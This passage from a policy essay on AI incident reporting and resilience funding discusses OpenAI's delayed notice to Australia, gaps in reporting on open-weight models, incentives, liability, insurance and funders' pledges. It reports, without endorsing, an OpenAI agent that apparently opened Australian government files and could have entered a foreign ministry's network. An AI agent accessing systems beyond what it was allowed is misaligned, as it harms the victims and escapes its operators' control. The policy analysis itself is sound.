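OpenAI told the Australian government that it had used the time for "validating and investigating the facts". That would justify delaying the full account, but in a first notice OpenAI could have reported only that one of its agents appeared to have opened certain files at a certain time. If the company had also reviewed its agents' logs every month, it would have found the access by 18 July. A notice within five days would then have reached Australia by 23 July, seven weeks before the email.

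The agency could fix its own part in the delay with little effort. It could publish a security contact that is monitored at all hours, send it a harmless test message twice a year, and record how long the message takes to reach someone who can act. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said the investigation would look at why government systems had not detected the access themselves.

The case also raises the question of how to protect those who report incidents. OpenAI found the access while reviewing its own models' behaviour, which governments should want companies to do. A government taskforce is now considering whether the access was a crime, and other companies may conclude that it is safer not to look. But complete immunity would remove a reason to prevent such incidents and could leave victims without a remedy. The aviation rule is a compromise that reduces penalties for unintentional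 violations if a company reports them promptly, but does not protect it in cases of crime or serious harm. OpenAI would have missed aviation's ten-day limit, because it sent its email at least 29 days after finding the access.

An agent's attack on a foreign government could also look like the work of another state. In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios reported on the two countries' talks after their leaders' summit in September 2026, when Washington announced the incident channel. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, Washington could use the channel to explain that no one had ordered it. But Washington would first have to know about the incident, and any duty the company had to report it would be to a state office in California, within 15 days. The channel will be of little use for fast-moving incidents unless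 companies also have to alert the federal government quickly.

### Incidents that no developer can see

OpenAI could trace both incidents because it ran the models itself and had records of what they did. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no such records, so a duty to report that starts when the developer becomes aware of an incident may never take effect.

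The laws leave further gaps. California and New York cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and outside estimates put some capable open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, well below that. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but does not require it. Someone who retrains a model to commit crimes will not report themselves. Bengio and colleagues note that it is also unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm.

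The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse. It recommends shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents and research on tools to trace harmful models and their actions to their source. Until such tracing works, reports have to come from people who see the effects.

| Who can report | What they can often see | What they usually cannot see |
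|---|---|---|
| Victims | The messages, files and payments involved, and the loss | Whether the offender used AI, and which model |
| Platforms that host models | Uploads of models modified for harm, who uploaded them and how many people downloaded them | What people do with a copy at home |
| Security firms | The same tools and methods in attacks on several clients | Attacks on organisations that have no security firm |
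| Police | Models, training data and saved conversations on seized computers | Offenders they have not caught |

In July 2025, Ukraine's cyber emergency team, CERT-UA, reported an attack in the country with malicious software that used an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba to write commands for the infected computer. CERT-UA linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The software reached the model through a Hugging Face service, so a hosting company might have been able to help investigators. If the attackers had run the model on their own server, investigators could have discovered its use only by examining the software or the server.

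A report form for these cases should therefore start with questions about the harm and the method, and allow "unknown" as an answer about the model. It should also include a question about how the person reporting knows that AI was involved, because the evidence can range from strong, such as a model file on a seized laptop, to very weak, such as an unusually fluent email. Investigators can compare a file's digital fingerprint with those from other cases, but changing even one of the model's weights changes the fingerprint.

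Uneven reporting can also mislead anyone deciding where to spend money. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 attempts at misuse go through hosted models and 40 through open-weight ones. If companies detect and report half of the attempts on hosted models, but only one in 20 of those on open-weight models is recorded, the records will show 30 hosted attempts and 2 open-weight ones. Open-weight models will then appear to account for about 6 per cent of misuse when their true share is 40 per cent. In that example, a measure outside the model did better than improved safeguards once the open-weight share exceeded about 7 per cent, so a planner relying on the records would favour the wrong investment.

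Comparing two independent sets of records can give a rough idea of how many incidents are missing from both. If police know of 80 cases, security firms know of 60, and 12 cases appear in both sets, the firms have found 15 per cent of the cases known to police. If they have found the same share of all cases, there are about 400 in total, although the two sets together contain only 128. The estimate will be too low if victims who hire a security firm are more likely to call the police. Both police and firms would have to record enough detail to match cases, such as the date, the type of attack and a coded identifier for the victim.

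## Paying for resilience and assigning responsibility

A government can learn from good incident records which protections are missing, but someone then has to pay for them. Bengio and colleagues give two reasons why organisations spend too little on resilience. The benefits are spread across so many people that no single organisation gains enough to justify the cost, and AI developers bear only part of the harm their products can cause.

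### Why each party invests too little

Suppose a shared team that repairs hospital software would cost £10 million a year and prevent £40 million of expected harm from AI-assisted attacks. The AI developer would bear £4 million of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. Twenty hospital groups would lose £1 million each, and four million patients would lose £4 each through cancelled treatment. Society would gain four times what it spent, but no single party would gain as much as £10 million, so none would pay for it alone.

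They could share the cost. If each paid a quarter of what it stood to gain, the developer would pay £1 million, each hospital group £250,000 and each patient £1, and all of them would still benefit. But if the team protects every hospital whether or not it has paid, each group has a reason to let the others pay. Collecting £1 from each of four million people is also impractical, except through tax.

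The developer also has a reason to take too little care. Suppose it could prevent the same £40 million of harm by spending £6 million on better safeguards. Society would gain £34 million, but the developer would save only £4 million, so it would lose £2 million. Bengio and colleagues add that developers have limited ability, as well as limited incentive, to invest in resilience. For example, an AI company cannot replace a hospital's old scanner.

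### Rewards for building protection

Bengio and colleagues list the main ways governments can change these sums, without recommending any. The best-known precedents come from other fields.

A tax credit lowers the cost for whoever acts. A 30 per cent credit would cut the hospital team's cost to £7 million, still more than the developer's £4 million gain, so the credit would have to exceed 60 per cent before the developer would pay for the team. In 1983 the United States gave companies a credit worth half the cost of clinical trials for drugs against rare diseases, and seven years of exclusive sales. Companies had brought roughly ten such drugs to market in the previous decade, and regulators have approved several hundred since. Because the two rewards came together, nobody can say how much the credit achieved alone. Companies may also claim a credit for work they would have done anyway, and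 a credit is worth nothing to a public hospital that pays no tax on profits.

Public procurement can let one buyer receive all the benefits. A health service that spent £10 million on protection for all 20 hospital groups would gain £20 million. It could also require protections in its contracts, such as a way for staff to halt an AI agent. In 1962 the American government bought practically all the integrated circuits (early computer chips) sold, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 the average price had fallen from about $50 to less than $2.50, and private customers bought most of the circuits. Procurement can fail if the government chooses a technology that soon becomes outdated, and a small country's orders may be too small to influence a global supplier.

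With an advance market commitment, a government or donor promises to buy a product that does not exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a specification. This could persuade a company to develop a cheap sewage test for unknown pathogens. In 2009 donors committed $1.5 billion to vaccines for poorer countries against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. Three vaccines qualified, and within about ten years more than 150 million children had received one, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Two of the vaccines were already at a late stage of development, so the commitment probably did more to increase supply than to encourage invention. A fixed specification is also risky when attackers adapt, because a product that meets it may no longer work by the time it is ready.

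A prize pays only for success, so the entrants carry the risk. If a team has a one-in-four chance of winning and must spend £5 million, the prize has to be worth more than £20 million to it, including publicity and later sales. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross about 140 miles of desert, and the best entry travelled less than eight miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. It took another 15 years for a company to offer driverless taxi rides to the general public. Prizes are better at producing prototypes than at getting people to use them, and DARPA's later contest for repairing software has the same limitation.

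### Liability and insurance

Liability raises the developer's share of the harm. In the hospital example, the developer would pay for its own £6 million safeguards once it bore more than 15 per cent of the £40 million harm. It would pay for the £10 million team only if it bore more than 25 per cent. It would therefore choose the cheaper protection first, which is what society would want.

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress increased shipowners' liability and made them prove they could pay. Tanker spills in American waters fell sharply over the next decade, but the same law also phased in double hulls, so it is hard to isolate the effect of liability.

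Liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what the company is worth. A developer worth £5 billion that causes £50 billion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it. Victims also have to prove which model caused the harm, which may be impossible with an open-weight model. Liability can also drive useful products off the market. In the 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine led several American manufacturers to stop selling it, and Congress set up a compensation fund, paid for by a tax on each dose.

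Insurance replaces an uncertain future loss with a yearly premium and gives the insurer a reason to demand precautions. An insurer that covered all 20 hospital groups could spend £10 million on the team and save £20 million in claims. However, an insured hospital may become less careful if the insurer does not check its precautions.

Ordinary insurance also relies on losses happening independently. If 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing £10 million in a given year, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the firms all use the same AI model and one flaw affects them all, the insurer may see no claims for decades and then £10 billion in claims at once.

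Insurers faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many began to exclude terrorism. In 2002 the American government agreed to share very large losses and required insurers to offer cover. The share of businesses with terrorism cover in surveys by the insurance broker Marsh rose from 27 per cent in 2003 to around 60 per cent a few years later. The policy made cover available but left taxpayers exposed to the worst losses.

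Insurers now cover some AI losses and exclude others. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer WR Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI systems that perform worse than promised, and some insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots in 2025. A hospital's cyber policy might therefore pay after an AI-assisted hack while its liability policy excludes harm from its own chatbot's bad advice.

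### What funders have promised and paid

Bengio and colleagues list five commitments to resilience, all announced before February 2026.

| Commitment | Purpose | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: $25 billion | Health and AI resilience | About $1 billion approved in eight months for all causes, with several hundred million paid |
| OpenAI: $50 million | AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity | Fully awarded, followed by a second $50 million |
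| Anthropic: $10 million | Research and policy ideas on AI's economic effects | Amount paid unclear |
| UK AI Security Institute: up to £4 million | Protecting societal systems, in grants of up to £200,000 | Awarded, but amount spent unclear |
| Microsoft and OpenAI: $2 million | Work such as watermarking and public education | First four recipients named in 2024, but results unclear |

The $25 billion pledge is much less certain than it looks. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, promised to spend at least $1 billion within a year. The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* describes this as an early part of the larger pledge. At $1 billion a year, the whole pledge would take 25 years.

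The foundation's spending has still grown quickly. It gave about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025. The figures for approvals and payments in 2026 come from a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

Only part of this money goes to resilience. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026), which relays a post by OpenAI's chief executive, reports more than $130 million in first resilience grants. They cover biological and cyber defence, effects on young people and the safety of AI models, so some of the money pays for safeguards in the models themselves. According to The Insider's *Фонд OpenAI выделит $250 млн на исследования об адаптации работников и экономик*, the foundation also promised $250 million to help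 workers and economies adapt to AI, which fits the 2026 edition's broad definition of resilience.

Some of the other grants fit it less well. OpenAI's original $50 million went to community organisations, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. The second $50 million went to 163 American nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism, according to the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). Recipients can spend the money as they choose, including on trying out AI tools, so it may support AI adoption as much as protection against AI.

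The British figures suggest a preference for research on the models. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, has more than £27 million from several funders. That is nearly seven times the £4 million for protecting societal systems.

All these sums are small beside the money going into AI. The three smallest commitments in the table total about $17 million, or 0.05 per cent of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relies on a report that cites unnamed people. If the $45 billion figure is right, OpenAI was using up about as much cash every day as its foundation awarded in its first round of resilience grants.

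These comparisons don't show how much resilience spending would be enough, because that depends on how much harm another million pounds would prevent. They also leave out ordinary public spending on hospitals, cyber security and disease surveillance, much of which would help against AI-enabled harm.

If this money depends on AI companies' shares, it could also shrink just when society most needs it. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation had assets of about $167 billion at the end of 2025, almost all of them shares or rights to shares in OpenAI. Those shares would probably lose value if an OpenAI model caused a disaster. The Standard's *Musk says every child in the US will get two SpaceX shares* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed 5 per cent of its shares to a "public good" fund, which could have the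 same weakness.

### What public bodies need

A public body that prepares for AI shocks needs people who understand the models and people who know how hospitals, banks and power grids work. Fifty specialists at a total annual cost of £150,000 each would come to £7.5 million a year, nearly twice the AI Security Institute's grants for societal systems.

These specialists need access to new models before release, company logs after an incident, and a current list of which public services depend on which suppliers. The institute can test models only as long as developers agree to it, so someone in government also needs the authority to demand records, order an infected network to be disconnected, and release emergency money the same day.

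A serious shock would involve several ministries. If an AI-assisted attack stopped card payments across a country, the finance ministry would deal with the banks, but pharmacies might be unable to sell medicines and benefit payments might not arrive. In Britain, one department leads the response to each kind of emergency, and the Cabinet Office helps to coordinate when several departments are involved. Ministers should decide in advance who leads when a technical fault turns into a health emergency. They could test the decision in an exercise in which the type of emergency changes halfway through, and time the handover.

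The developer, servers and victims in an AI incident may be in three different countries. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international health emergency. There is no comparable worldwide agreement for AI, and OpenAI's late email to Australia shows how late a warning can arrive without one.

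Money for public services could pay for some of this preparation. In October 2026 the Rockefeller Foundation and the OpenAI Foundation announced a $50 million partnership to help cities improve services with AI. In their applications, cities could ask for help keeping those services running when the AI fails.

### Countries with fewer resources

Jackson argues that resilience could give countries that did not develop the leading models an advantage. A country's net gain from AI is the benefit minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that adopts AI later can learn from others' mistakes and does not have to recover the cost of developing the models. In his illustration, a late starter whose losses are 5 per cent smaller eventually overtakes the leader.

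How much this matters depends on the size of the losses. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 96, while a second country starts five years later, gains the same and loses 91.2. The second country's total net gain overtakes the leader's about nine years after the leader started. If the leader loses only 20 a year and the second country 19, catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson's argument is therefore strongest if AI failures cause very large losses. It also doesn't address how the gains and losses are divided within a country, so a country could gain overall while its poorest people lose.

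Poorer countries can make protection cheaper by sharing it. In 2007 Caribbean governments set up a joint insurance fund that pays when the measured strength of a hurricane or earthquake exceeds a set threshold, without waiting for a damage assessment. After the 2010 earthquake, Haiti received nearly $8 million within about two weeks, which was about 20 times its premium but a tiny part of its losses. A similar fund could pay when a country's payment system has been down for 24 hours, which would avoid a dispute about whether AI caused the outage.

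### Assessing what companies contribute

Simons and colleagues' study of Microsoft offers a way to tell which protections a company provides and which it leaves to others. They sorted recommended practices for managing the risks of AI agents by whether they affect society's background vulnerability, the prevention of harm or recovery from it. This produced most of their 16 indicators. They added two, on how critical the agents' uses are and on AI for defence, because the recommendations covered these areas thinly. They then searched Microsoft's documents for 306 keywords, read the matches and kept 142 passages.

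Microsoft's documents describe a deliberate move from AI assistants to "digital workers" that act more independently. Many high-risk uses trigger an internal notification but are not banned, and the company's guidance leaves customers with much of the responsibility for safe use. Simons and colleagues chose Microsoft partly because it publishes an unusual amount about AI governance, which makes the gaps they found more significant.

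Counting passages alone would have been misleading. Limits on dangerous capabilities had the most passages, 25, and repairing errors had 15, also among the highest totals. Yet Simons and colleagues found that firm limits and remedies for people harmed were among the areas with weaker coverage. A company can write at length about a problem without promising to do anything, so someone has to separate the promises from the descriptions. The researchers leave to future research whether independent readers would classify the passages the same way.

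A government could use the indicators when it buys AI agents. For each indicator, the contract could specify whether the supplier or the customer is responsible.

### Whether resilience moves the burden to the public

Simons and colleagues acknowledge the objection that talk of resilience makes the spread of AI seem inevitable and leaves other people to adjust to it. They note that technology companies use the word in publicity for their charitable work and in arguments against regulation. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who runs its foundation's resilience programme, calls resilience "the work of our generation". Critics could reply that making a whole generation responsible makes it harder to hold any one company to account.

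The organisation that carries out a measure does not have to pay for it, which is the best answer to this objection. A developer can help to fund a hospital's backups even though it cannot run them. In the United States, a tax on oil supports a fund that pays to clean up spills when nobody can identify the polluter or the polluter cannot pay. A levy on AI companies could similarly pay for harm that nobody can trace to a particular model.

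CNA reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, which implies about $35 billion in 2026. A 1 per cent levy on the 2026 revenue would raise about $350 million, more than twice the foundation's first resilience grants, and elected governments would decide how to spend it. But companies might pass the levy on to customers, and it would raise little from a developer that gives its models away.

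The objection is right when the developer could have prevented the harm more cheaply. In the hospital example, the developer's £6 million safeguards would prevent as much harm as the £10 million team, so making the hospitals pay for the team would cost society £4 million more and charge the wrong people. The objection is also right when a government accepts a company's donations in place of rules the company ought to follow.

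The argument for refusing to prepare is weaker for harm that no developer can now prevent, such as fraud with an open-weight model that criminals have already downloaded. In such cases, refusing would hurt the victims without putting any pressure on the developer. But the public should not have to pay for all the preparation, particularly in countries that earn little from AI.
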